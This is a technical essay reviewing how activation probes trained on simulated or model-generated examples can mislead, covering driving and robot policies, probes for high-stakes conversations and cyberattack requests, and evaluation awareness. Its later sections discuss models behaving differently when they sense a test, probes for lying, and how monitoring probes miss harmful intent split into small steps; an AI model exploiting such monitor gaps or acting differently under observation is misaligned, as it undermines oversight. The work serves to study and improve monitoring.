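At 10 m/s, a simulated car with a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s² stops in 7.25 m. A real car on a wet road, with a delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 4 m/s², needs 15.5 m (the delays and decelerations are invented). If a pedestrian is 10 m ahead, "the car can stop in time" is true in the simulator but false on the road.

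The last part is the mix of states. If simulated pedestrians cross only at marked crossings, a probe can detect the painted stripes instead of the people. The dataset would also have no examples of someone stepping out between parked cars, so it could not show whether the network represents that case.

| Part | How it causes a false detection | How it causes a missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The program's rule matches something simpler that the network represents | The rule draws the line in a different place from the network |
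| Appearance | Positives and negatives look different for other reasons | The network does not respond to rendered objects |
| Dynamics | An unrealistic movement goes with the label | Objects move in ways the network has never encountered |
| Which states occur | The concept always appears together with something else | The cases that the network represents best are rare or absent |

### Training in one world and probing in the other

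Which error is more likely depends on where the agent was trained. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) describes a robot arm whose policy was trained by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation and then used to scan real targets, usually for 100 episodes per condition. Simulated images are familiar to such an agent, so a probe's score on them may be sound for the simulator. The mistake would be to assume that the concept is just as readable from real images.

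Agents trained on real data have the opposite problem, because simulated images are unfamiliar to them. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) ran existing robot policies in simulated copies of their real tests and compared how well they performed. For one of the two robots, the researchers averaged results over four colours of arm and gripper, because the arm's texture had changed during the real runs. They did not compare the policies' activations, but anyone who probes such a policy in simulation has the same problem with unfamiliar images.

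An invented example shows how misleading a probe score can then be. A driving agent has learned from real roads, and a probe can tell from its activations whether a pedestrian is ahead in 95% of real images, a corrected score of 0.9. A researcher without labelled real images renders 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian and 1,000 without. Only 200 of the rendered pedestrians trigger the network's pedestrian representation, and none of the empty scenes do. The other 800 pedestrians produce activations just like those for an empty road.

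At best, a probe outputs "yes" for the 200 pedestrians that the network registers and "no" for everything else. It is right in 1,200 of 2,000 cases, so its accuracy is 60% and its corrected score is 0.2. The researcher wrongly concludes that the network barely represents pedestrians.

More scenes from the same simulator would only make the 0.2 more precise. Reporting the two error rates separately would give a hint, since a probe with no false alarms and 80% misses has found something real. This probe might do much better on real images than on its training images, because the 200 pedestrians may be enough for it to learn the right weights. If the rendered pedestrians had all produced a weak response instead of none, the probe could have learned a lower threshold and scored well.

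Mixing real and simulated states can cause the opposite error. Nobody can film hundreds of children running in front of cars, so a researcher might render the positives and take the negatives from real drives. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025), robots learned to push an object by imitating real and simulated demonstrations, and binary probes on their networks could accurately distinguish real from simulated states. A probe for "child ahead" could likewise get a corrected score near 1 by detecting whether a scene is simulated. Adding rendered scenes of empty roads would expose this, because the probe would label them all "child ahead".

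In one experiment with the pushing robots, a second simulator stood in for the real world, and removing the visual differences between the two simulators lowered the success rate. The researchers explain that each simulator's physics required different actions, so the robot had to recognise which simulator it was in. More realistic images therefore do not always help if the dynamics still differ.

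### Labels from a simulator's internal variables

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022), Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues probed agents that see through a camera in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. In the Habitat simulator, Wijmans and colleagues studied agents that receive only their own position and heading and the goal's location, with no images. Both groups trained their agents by reinforcement learning.

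Recent work probes vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenVLA, and *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5. Both models learned by imitating demonstrations. All the states in the table come from simulators.

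| Agent | Concept | States | Score | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing agent, AI2-THOR | The spot just ahead is reachable | 28,000 for training, 20,000 for testing | AUC 0.75 | Lower for networks with an untrained memory |
| Blind agent, Habitat | The last action caused a collision | 1 million for training, 20,000 for testing | 98% accuracy | 50% for random guessing |
| Blind agent, Habitat | Map of the free space nearby | 5,000 test episodes | 32.5% overlap with the true map | 12.5% for an untrained agent |
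| OpenVLA | Relations such as "the bowl is on the plate" | 50 episodes | Above 90% accuracy in most layers | None |
| π0.5 | Share of the task that remains | Episodes from a set of 5,000 | r² of 0.95 | Shuffled labels |

### Reachable spots and collisions

Skilled navigation agents seldom bump into things or retrace their path, so their own runs contain few examples of either. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore recorded paths steered by a person, with deliberate collisions and detours, and ran every network along them. This gave all the networks the same states, including rare events, but the agents would not have taken these paths themselves.

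Their probe, a set of decision trees, predicted whether the spot ahead of the agent was reachable, and did worse for spots behind it. The labels were approximate, because a spot counted as reachable if it was within about 0.7 grid steps of a reachable point on the simulator's grid. A spot just inside the edge of a table could therefore be labelled reachable.

That AUC of 0.75 came from an agent searching for a named object. For agents heading to given coordinates, even untrained networks predicted reachability well in every direction. These agents also receive the distance and direction to the target, so Dwivedi and colleagues ran them once with a blank image and once with noise in place of the target reading. With a blank image, the spots behind the agent became the most predictable. They suggest this is because a change in the distance to the target shows that the agent has just moved,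 so the spot it came from must be free. The label was meant to test whether the network detects obstacles, but a probe could partly predict it from the agent's movement.

The two navigation studies got very different results for collisions. Dwivedi and colleagues' probes predicted them poorly for every network, while a linear probe on the blind agents reached 98%, and ten of the 3,072 activations were enough for 96%. A blind agent can find walls only by running into them, so it has more need to register a collision. But the probes may also have done poorly on the seeing agents because a person chose the actions. Dwivedi and colleagues describe only the image and the target as inputs to the object-search agents' networks. When a person chooses the action, such a network has no direct record that the agent tried to move forward. Probing the same agents while they choose their own actions, including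 early checkpoints that still collide often, would help to separate these explanations.

The 98% should also be compared with a better baseline than random guessing. Wijmans and colleagues picked their training samples at random and do not describe balancing them. If, hypothetically, 10% of steps ended in a collision, Allchin's correction for unbalanced data would convert the 98% to a score of 0.8, which is still a strong result.

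It is less clear how well this would carry over to a real robot, because the simulated sensors and movements have no noise. In the simulator, a step forward covers exactly 25 cm unless something is in the way, so any shorter step reveals a collision. A real robot's wheels slip on carpet, and its unobstructed steps might vary between 21 and 27 cm. A light collision that shortens a step to 23 cm would then look normal. Wijmans and colleagues list the lack of noise in the agent's movements as a limitation.

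For the maps, the researchers trained a larger network to draw the free space within 2.5 m of the agent's path, using the agent's final memory. Such a network can learn what houses usually look like, and it often drew a second wall parallel to the one the agent had followed, as in a corridor. The untrained agent is a useful control because a network drawing maps from its memory could learn the same patterns. A stronger control would receive the list of places the agent had visited, since those must all be free.

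A second experiment shows that the memory holds useful information. Wijmans and colleagues gave an agent's final memory to a new agent and trained it to make the same trip. The new agent's path efficiency was 85%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent, and it often took shortcuts. Memories from an untrained agent did not help. But the researchers found no conclusive evidence that maps could be drawn from the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that agents that can see solve the task in simpler ways, so the result for blind agents may not apply to most real robots, which have cameras.

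### Robot policies that follow instructions

Lu and colleagues wrote functions that detect relations between objects in the LIBERO simulator and ran them while OpenVLA carried out ten tasks, with five successful episodes per task. They kept whole episodes together when splitting the data. They also dropped any label that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of training frames, but did not balance the rest. A label that is true in 5% of frames passes this filter, so a probe could exceed 90% accuracy by always giving the most common answer. Still, probes on the first layer did clearly worse than the others even though they could use the same shortcut, so the later layers probably do contain information about the scene.

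The tasks also allow shortcuts. Each instruction describes where the target bowl is, for example in the top drawer, and everything except the two bowls starts in the same place each time. A probe for "the bowl is in the drawer" could rely on the words of the instruction. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of variety made the labels much easier to predict. They also use the probes to monitor the robot while it works. Successful episodes are a poor sample for that purpose because they include few examples of the problems a monitor is most needed for, such as a bowl slipping from the gripper.

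Bhardwaj and colleagues defined the remaining share of a task as

τ = 1 − t / T

where t is the current step and T is the length of a successful episode. Then they named a different object in the instruction, such as an apple instead of a pear, and kept the images the same. The robot had made no progress towards the new goal, so τ should have returned to about 1, but the probe's output hardly changed.

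The probe's output may have accurately reflected the network, though. When the researchers let the robot act on changed instructions in a fruit-picking task, it went for the original fruit in all ten trials. They trained another probe with changed instructions among its examples, all labelled 1. Its output stayed near 1 for changed instructions, but its r² on ordinary episodes fell to 0.33. Because every changed instruction had the same label, this probe could succeed by detecting that the instruction did not fit the scene, without estimating progress towards the new goal.

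In another test, they added noise, blur, colour shifts or obstructions to the camera images partway through an episode, and the estimate of progress stalled. The robot was acting on the same degraded images, so it may really have stopped making progress, although the stall looks like a missed detection caused by the change in appearance. Degrading the images from a recorded successful episode would distinguish these explanations, because the true labels would not change.

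Simulators can also label every pixel. *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces LIBERO-Probing, which re-renders LIBERO's training scenes to obtain exact depths and object outlines, then trains a small nonlinear probe on a frozen model. The states come from the demonstrations, so a good probe score would not cover states outside them that a policy reaches through its own mistakes.

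Some concepts, such as a walking robot's friction with the ground, are hard to label outside a simulator. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), researchers often train a "teacher" policy that receives such variables directly, then train a "student" to imitate it using only a history of the robot's own measurements. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes such a student for a four-legged robot. After training, the researchers froze the student and trained a decoder to recover foot contacts, terrain shape and outside forces from its activations, using labels from the simulator. They take the decoder's success as a strong sign that the policy uses this information to make decisions. Estimating these variables would help the student copy a teacher that received them, but only changing the activations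 would show whether the estimates affect the robot's steps.

### Does a simulated probe work on real data?

The direct test of transfer is to train a probe on simulated states, freeze it, and score it on real recordings from the same network. For the walking robot, force sensors in the feet could supply real contact labels. Dwivedi, Wijmans, Lu, Bhardwaj and their colleagues tested their probes only in simulation, so their scores don't measure how much accuracy a probe loses on real data. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that transfer to real robots remains an open question.

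Object detection, in which networks locate objects in images, provides indirect evidence. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues' review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), describes how detectors trained on synthetic images often do worse on real ones. A probe's performance might drop less than a detector's, because the probe has far fewer weights to fit to the simulator's quirks, or it might drop more, because the network underneath the probe cannot adapt. Lomasov and colleagues' chess probes lost about eight percentage points on Chess960, which gives a rough idea of how much even a mild change of states can affect a probe when the network is frozen.

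### Remedies and where they fail

Hofmeijer and colleagues divide most remedies for detectors into two groups. Diversification adds variety to the training images, and alignment trains the network to produce similar features for different kinds of image. Alignment is no use for probing an existing agent, because it changes the weights the researcher wants to study.

Randomised rendering is a form of diversification that suits probes. The simulator varies textures, lighting, clothing and camera settings at random so that none of them correlates with the label. This would remove the bright-jacket artefact if the scenes without pedestrians also contained bright objects. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a study in which more variation in simulated images of military vehicles improved a detector. But that detector could learn from the new images, while a probed agent stays frozen. If the agent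 does not respond to rendered pedestrians, whatever they wear, variety will not help. A simulator also cannot randomise what it does not model, such as raindrops on the lens.

Changing one factor at a time is more informative than changing everything at once. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator for pictures of fictional robots that separately controls the labelling rule, how often each body part occurs and how visible it is. A driving simulator with similar controls could show whether a probe fails because pedestrians are rare, small or badly lit.

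A small real test set is probably the best value for money. With 100 balanced real images, the standard error of a 95% accuracy is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

This is easily enough to expose the error in the pedestrian example, where the simulated images gave 60%, but not to tell 95% from 92%. The calculation assumes independent images, and 100 frames from five drives contain much less information than 100 independent ones. If 2% of driving takes place in snow, only about two of the images will show it. The set is also too small to train a new probe, since each layer of π0.5's language backbone has 2,048 activations. A low score on real images can therefore show that there is a problem, but not what causes it.

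To help find the cause, the researcher can recreate a real scene in the simulator and compare the probe's answers for this matched pair of images, which should have the same label. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024) describes a similar setup for a surgical robot. A policy trained by reinforcement learning controls the real robot while a simulator copies the position of its gripper. The policy receives either real camera images or simulated images that another network has made more realistic. The policy and the robot are the same in both conditions, so a difference in success suggests that the images are responsible.

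Pairs work only if the two scenes match. Soft tissue, for example, can fold differently in the simulator even when the gripper is in the right place. If the agent has a memory, the histories must match too. Since each pair shows the same state twice, pairs cannot be used to check whether the simulator produces states in the right proportions.

Reweighting corrects the proportions. Each simulated state x gets the weight

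w(x) = p_real(x) / p_sim(x)

where the two terms are its frequencies in the real world and in the simulator. In an invented dataset of 1,000 simulated images, 5% show night, while 30% of real driving takes place at night. Each night image gets a weight of 6 and each day image about 0.74. If a probe is right on 95% of day images and 70% of night ones, its accuracy falls from about 94% to 87.5% after reweighting, which is closer to what it would achieve on the road.

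The estimate becomes less precise, because 50 night images now account for 30% of the result. The usual formula for the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

gives about 430 instead of 1,000. Reweighting also assumes that simulated night images affect the network as real ones do. In the pedestrian example, where most rendered pedestrians left no trace in the activations, correcting the share of night scenes would do nothing to fix that. Conditions that the simulator never produces have no images to weight at all.

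## Examples written by language models: probes on language-model agents

Many current agents are language models trained partly by reinforcement learning. Such an agent acts by writing commands or queries to other programs, which return their results as text. Its state is therefore a document containing its instructions, the conversation and any results so far. The model splits this document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a separate list of activations for every token.

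No one has an exact program for deciding whether a conversation is high-stakes, as there is for deciding whether a king is in check. Real examples of the situations developers most want to detect are also scarce. Researchers therefore usually ask a second language model to write the examples, and often to label them. The prompt serves as a loose definition of the concept, and the second model replaces the simulator. Two models may apply the same definition differently, and unlike a simulator, they store no positions or distances that could be used to check a label.

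The studies below test probes on chat conversations, single requests or short passages of text, not on records of agents carrying out tasks. ToolACE comes closest, but it is a synthetic collection of conversations in which a model calls other programs.

### Turning "high-stakes" into examples

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, the examples relied too heavily on particular words to signal the stakes, so the team split the generation into steps.

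GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is illegally dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's pupils lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, keeping the two as similar as possible. The researchers varied the messages' tone, language, length and style. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and its confidence in that rating on the same scale. The researchers dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8, which left about 8,000.

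In practice, "high-stakes" means that GPT-4o gives a rating of at least 8. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the term instead of a broader one. They rated 20 examples from each test set by hand. Their ratings agreed with GPT-4o's labels in 87% of cases and with each other in 78%, so GPT-4o's interpretation is at least not unusual. But they had removed ambiguous cases from the test sets as well, so these scores do not cover the many borderline cases in real conversations.

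### From generated messages to collected ones

On new messages from the same generator, the probes had an AUC above 0.99. On six outside collections, including medical notes, social media posts and chatbot conversations, their average AUC was about 0.916. This means they ranked about 8% of positive–negative pairs in the wrong order, up from under 1%.

The outside collections differ from the training data in vocabulary and length. Generated messages averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for the outside collections ranged from 23 to 804. Length alone does not explain the results, because the probes scored 0.90 on the collection with the shortest messages and 0.95 on one that averaged 276 tokens.

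McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the probes' errors have different causes in different collections. In the social media posts, the probes often gave false alarms on short remarks without context, such as a question about a schedule. Some prompts in another collection referred to culturally specific practices that the training examples did not cover. In ToolACE, the stakes can depend on where the model is used. Looking up a share price is routine in most conversations but may be high-stakes if a trading company acts on the answer, and the probes missed many such cases. This is a serious problem for agents, because the consequences of an action often depend on facts outside the text.

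The probe would also be a weaker alarm than its AUC of 0.916 suggests. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes (an invented figure), only about 30% of its alarms would be correct.

Adding just 32 real labelled examples from the collections clearly improved the probes. The generated data still helped when 256 real examples were available, so it makes sense to use both.

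### Words that give away the label

A simple classifier that counts words without regard to order correctly classified 88.9% of McKenzie and colleagues' training messages, a corrected score of 0.78. Words such as "crisis" and "crucial" indicated high stakes, while "minor" and "delightful" indicated low stakes. The researchers removed the messages with the most revealing words, but the probe still relied on some of those words. It wrongly flagged a message about someone going through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". The probe can't be relying only on vocabulary, because a classifier based only on word statistics did far worse than the probe on the outside collections.

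Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to prevent this kind of leakage with matched pairs, much like the near misses proposed for Hex. They studied the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each pair, they took one to three sentences from an old book as a template. GPT-4o then wrote one passage with the concept and one without, both following the template's sentence structure. In one pair for ambition, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and a woman posts that she needs her followers to see something.

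The researchers used a separate prompt to have GPT-4o label all the passages again, and kept only the pairs in which the two passages got different labels. This left 11,854 passages for ambition. A probe can't do well on them by recognising the template, because each template appears once with each label.

A probe for ambition in Llama-3-8B could still get most of its score from vocabulary alone. Before its first layer, a language model gives each token a fixed list of numbers that does not depend on the tokens around it. Averaging these lists over a passage preserves which words it contains but not their order. A probe on this average reached 87% accuracy, or 0.74 as a corrected score, compared with 92%, or 0.84, for a probe on the last token's activations in the final layer.

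That doesn't make all of it an artefact, since people do express ambition with words like "aim". Passages that use the same words in another sense, such as aiming a camera at a million lights, would show how much the probe depends on the words themselves. Abdelwahab and colleagues instead randomised the labels or the model's input during training, and accuracy fell to about 50% in both cases. As in the chess example at the start, random labels can't expose a cue that correlates with the true label.

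They also ran the probes on generated stories of 32 sentences, of which only two showed the concept. With the last token's activations, the average output rose above 0.5 at those two sentences and fell afterwards. With an average over the whole story so far, the pattern disappeared. They take this as a sign that the model does more than register which words occur. But averaging over the whole story mixes the two relevant sentences with 30 others, which would hide the pattern in any case. Averaging the fixed word lists over the current sentence alone would be a fairer comparison.

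Abdelwahab and colleagues warn that test accuracy may be misleading because the same model wrote the training passages, the test passages and the stories. They have no test set of naturally occurring text, so the gap between synthetic and realistic data is unknown for these four concepts.

### How many examples a probe needs

A larger dataset helps only if the additional examples contain something new. Checkervarty (2026) studied this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, an October 2026 preprint by one independent researcher. The study covered three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

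Four language models each wrote 600 examples per concept from a general prompt and 600 more from a detailed one. The general prompt contained a definition and one example, and the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these examples and tested them on 14 sets of conversations: four for high stakes, four for harm and six for instructions. Apart from ToolACE, the test sets are mostly chat conversations and medical texts.

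To compare how quickly the probes learn, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUC at each training size n:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k is the curve's steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples n at which the probe has made half of its total gain. For example, if the AUC rises from 0.5 towards 0.9, it reaches 0.7 at n = m.

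The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high stakes, 22 for harm and 164 for instructions. The instructions figure probably understates the difficulty, because it excludes curves that hardly rose, most of which were for instructions. Individual estimates are also rough, since the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the remaining curves.

A small half-gain size can accompany a poor final score, and adding examples can lower the score. With 590 examples written from a generic prompt, the instruction probes on the main model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, averaged an AUC of only 0.71. For one of the four writing models, the score fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. The detailed prompt raised the average to 0.84, with results ranging from 0.71 to 0.93 depending on which model wrote the examples.

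Checkervarty compares these scores with a ceiling of 0.98, which the same kind of probe reached when trained on other conversations from the test sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the two classes in these sets, but some of that information may be an artefact. In one of the instruction sets, every reply that fails to follow the instruction is a refusal made from a template. A probe trained on this set can learn to recognise the template, which would raise the ceiling without making the probe better at detecting whether a reply follows an instruction.

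Real data also contributed to the scores of the probes trained on generated data. Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by testing it on labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets. A developer with no real conversations couldn't do this and might get lower scores.

### Training on one kind and testing on the others

The six instruction sets cover different failures. In one, the assistant refuses a harmless request. In another, it receives a new document but repeats its answer about the previous one. A probe that has learned to recognise refusals is of little use for detecting repeated answers.

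Checkervarty measured this by training a probe on one kind of example and scoring it on the others. When the writing models produced both the training and scoring examples, the median AUC was 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions. With existing conversations from the same sources as the test sets, the scores were lower but the three concepts ranked in the same order.

| Concept | Trained and scored on generated examples | Trained on generated examples, scored on the test sets | Trained and scored on existing conversations | Trained on existing conversations, scored on the test sets |
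|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Harm | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Instructions | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Probes trained on generated examples scored 0.13 to 0.18 lower when the scoring examples came from the test sets, while those trained on existing conversations lost almost nothing. One likely reason is that generated text contains patterns that correlate with the label in every kind of conversation the model writes. A probe that detects such a pattern would transfer well between kinds of generated conversation and fail elsewhere. These results call for some caution because the preprint gives the same six test-set figures for a second calculation, which averages over the training kinds instead. One of the two descriptions may be wrong.

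A further experiment supports the idea that coverage matters more than the difficulty of each kind. For instructions, the median half-gain size was 11 examples when all were of the same kind as the test set, and 117 when they came from the full mixture. For high stakes, the figures were 7 and 8. Removing the test set's own kind from the mixture left 95% of the gain for high stakes but only 67% for instructions.

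Probes may transfer well between kinds of high-stakes conversation partly because words for illness, danger or money separate the classes in every set. The high-stakes sets lack the pairs used in the instruction sets and three of the four harm sets, where a positive and a negative share the same user message, so a probe that detects only the topic does no better than chance.

Checkervarty also offers a rule for planning a dataset. If a concept has K kinds of conversation and T is the transfer score, the mixture should need about

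R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind would. For instructions, K is 6 and the generated examples give T = 0.80, so R is 3.0. The measured median was 6.3. With existing conversations, T = 0.59 gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The rule can thus underestimate the need when T comes from generated examples, which are the only ones a developer has before deployment.

Of the four high-stakes sets, ToolACE is the most like an agent's work and was the hardest for the probes. Probes trained on 590 examples generated with the detailed prompt averaged 0.82 on ToolACE and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other three sets. Probes trained on other ToolACE conversations scored almost perfectly, so the weakness is in the generated examples.

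### Replies that the probed model did not write

When a probe is used on a reply from another model, the probed model is processing the text rather than generating it. In reinforcement learning, such data is called off-policy, because the agent's own policy for choosing actions did not produce it. The Sokoban studies avoided off-policy data by labelling each agent's own later behaviour.

Kirch, Dower and colleagues examined the problem for language models in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026). According to Checkervarty, they found that the effect of how the examples are made varies greatly between behaviours, and is largest for those that depend on the intent behind a reply and smallest for those visible in its surface form. They also conclude that closing the gap between domains may require much more diverse training data.

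It makes sense that intent matters. Whether a reply is a list is visible in the text, so it makes little difference who wrote it. But a false statement can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on the writer's intent. A model that reads another model's lie may represent the statement as false without being in the state it would be in when lying itself. A probe trained on such examples could then detect falsehood in general and flag every mistake as a lie.

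Having the probed model write its own examples of lying is difficult because it may seldom lie unprompted. If a researcher instructs it to lie, the probe can succeed by detecting the instruction in the text. Deleting the instruction before recording the activations removes this cue, but the activations then come from a reply that the model would probably not have written in that context. A collection of unprompted lies, even a small one, is a better test set.

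Checkervarty's study does not show how much this matters for its concepts. Its harmful and disobedient replies come from templates, existing collections and other constructed pairs, and the preprint does not describe any of them as written by the probed model.

### Short examples and long inputs

An agent's record can become very long as the agent reads files and receives results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show that a probe trained only on short inputs can fail on long ones. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not in an agent's actions. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini services.

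The training data is only partly synthetic. Security experts collected the short attack requests, and many of the negatives came from ordinary user traffic. This difference in source could create an artefact, so the researchers added harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 6.7% of these questions and 0.7% of ordinary short requests.

The long attacks consisted of attack requests inserted before, after or between large amounts of program code. The long ordinary prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 10,000 for a short attack.

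| How the probe combines the tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weights, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

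The plain average fails when a short attack is buried in a long input. Suppose, for illustration, that each token of an attack scores +10 and every other token scores −1. With 100 tokens of each, the average is 4.5. With the same 100 attack tokens among 900,000, the average is about −1, almost the same as for harmless code.

Taking the highest score solves this but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to set off the alarm, a 1,000-token prompt gives a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time. Averaging over short stretches is a compromise, since a single odd token is no longer enough to set off the alarm.

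These results are good evidence that length causes the gap, because changing how the probe combined the tokens removed most of the misses while the network stayed the same. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute. However, Kramár and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds using only short prompts. The error rates in the table do not show whether long attacks still scored slightly above long harmless prompts. If they did, a lower threshold for long inputs would have caught some of the missed attacks.

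The long attacks are also artificial, because each contains a complete request surrounded by unrelated code. An agent might instead take many small steps that are harmful only together. No short stretch of text would then reveal the harm, so a probe that looks for the worst ten tokens could miss it.

### Does the probe detect a test or its format?

Language models may behave differently if they recognise that someone is testing them. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and have looked for it with probes. They commonly use questions from public benchmarks as positives and ordinary chat messages as negatives. But benchmark questions usually follow a fixed layout, such as four answers marked A to D, and chat messages rarely do, so the probe might detect only the layout.

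An earlier paper, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), checked for some simple shortcuts by comparing its probes with random probes and with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. These comparisons can rule out some cues, but not the possibility that a probe recognises multiple-choice questions.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied whether a prompt was a test independently of its format. The dataset has four groups: the usual benchmark questions, the usual chat messages, chat messages that another language model rewrote as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark called MuTual, which are meant to represent tests that look like conversation. The benchmark questions and the original chat messages had matching lengths.

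One probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and chat messages, and a second was trained on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

| Prompt | Intended label | Trained on two groups | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening line from MuTual | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
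| Chat message | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat message rewritten as a benchmark question | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

If the four groups were weighted equally, the first probe's corrected score would be about 0.02. The probe did almost perfectly on the two groups it was trained on, so testing it on held-out examples from those groups would not have revealed the problem. Rewriting chat messages in academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the layout caused the problem, not the formal style.

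The rewriting also introduced an artefact, because some rewritten questions included an answer, which real benchmark questions do not. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the first probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but the evidence for this is weaker. Each of the four groups has a different origin, so the probe could learn that MuTual lines are positive and chat messages negative, and that original benchmark questions are positive and rewritten ones negative. It would then get a high score without representing whether anyone is testing the model. The held-out prompts came from the same four groups, so testing on them could not rule this out. A single opening line from MuTual may also contain no sign that it belongs to a test.

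Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. The prompts may look like requests from real users, in which case the model has no sign that they are tests. A probe that had only learned to tell the four sources apart could easily produce the same result. Training the probes on all but one source and testing them on the one left out would help to decide between these explanations.

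Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a probe on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says outright that the model is talking to a real user, and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe is the average difference between the activations for the two prompts, so it can't learn a benchmark's layout from these pairs. They then tested it on chat messages and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, using six models with 7 to 49 billion weights.

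The AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, but below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. Success at the best layer is better evidence than a high score from a probe trained on benchmarks. Still, MASK questions differ from chat messages in subject and form as well as in being tests. Heidari and colleagues concluded from a control with random directions that the result was specific to evaluation awareness. The control shows that the choice of direction matters, but it can't separate the effect of being a test from the effect of the format, because the two vary together in the test data.

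They also added the probe's direction to the activations while four of the models were writing. This made the models mention being tested more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction is therefore somewhat connected to the idea of evaluation, as expected from prompts that mention an evaluator, but this does not show that the probe uses that idea to separate MASK questions from chat messages. Across individual MASK questions, the probe's output was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test.

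Devbunova's four groups are public and would allow a more direct check. If rewriting chat messages as benchmark questions did not change the scores from Heidari and colleagues' probe, format could not explain the probe's results. If it moved the scores towards those of real benchmark questions, the probe would be responding at least partly to format, even though none of its training examples had that format.
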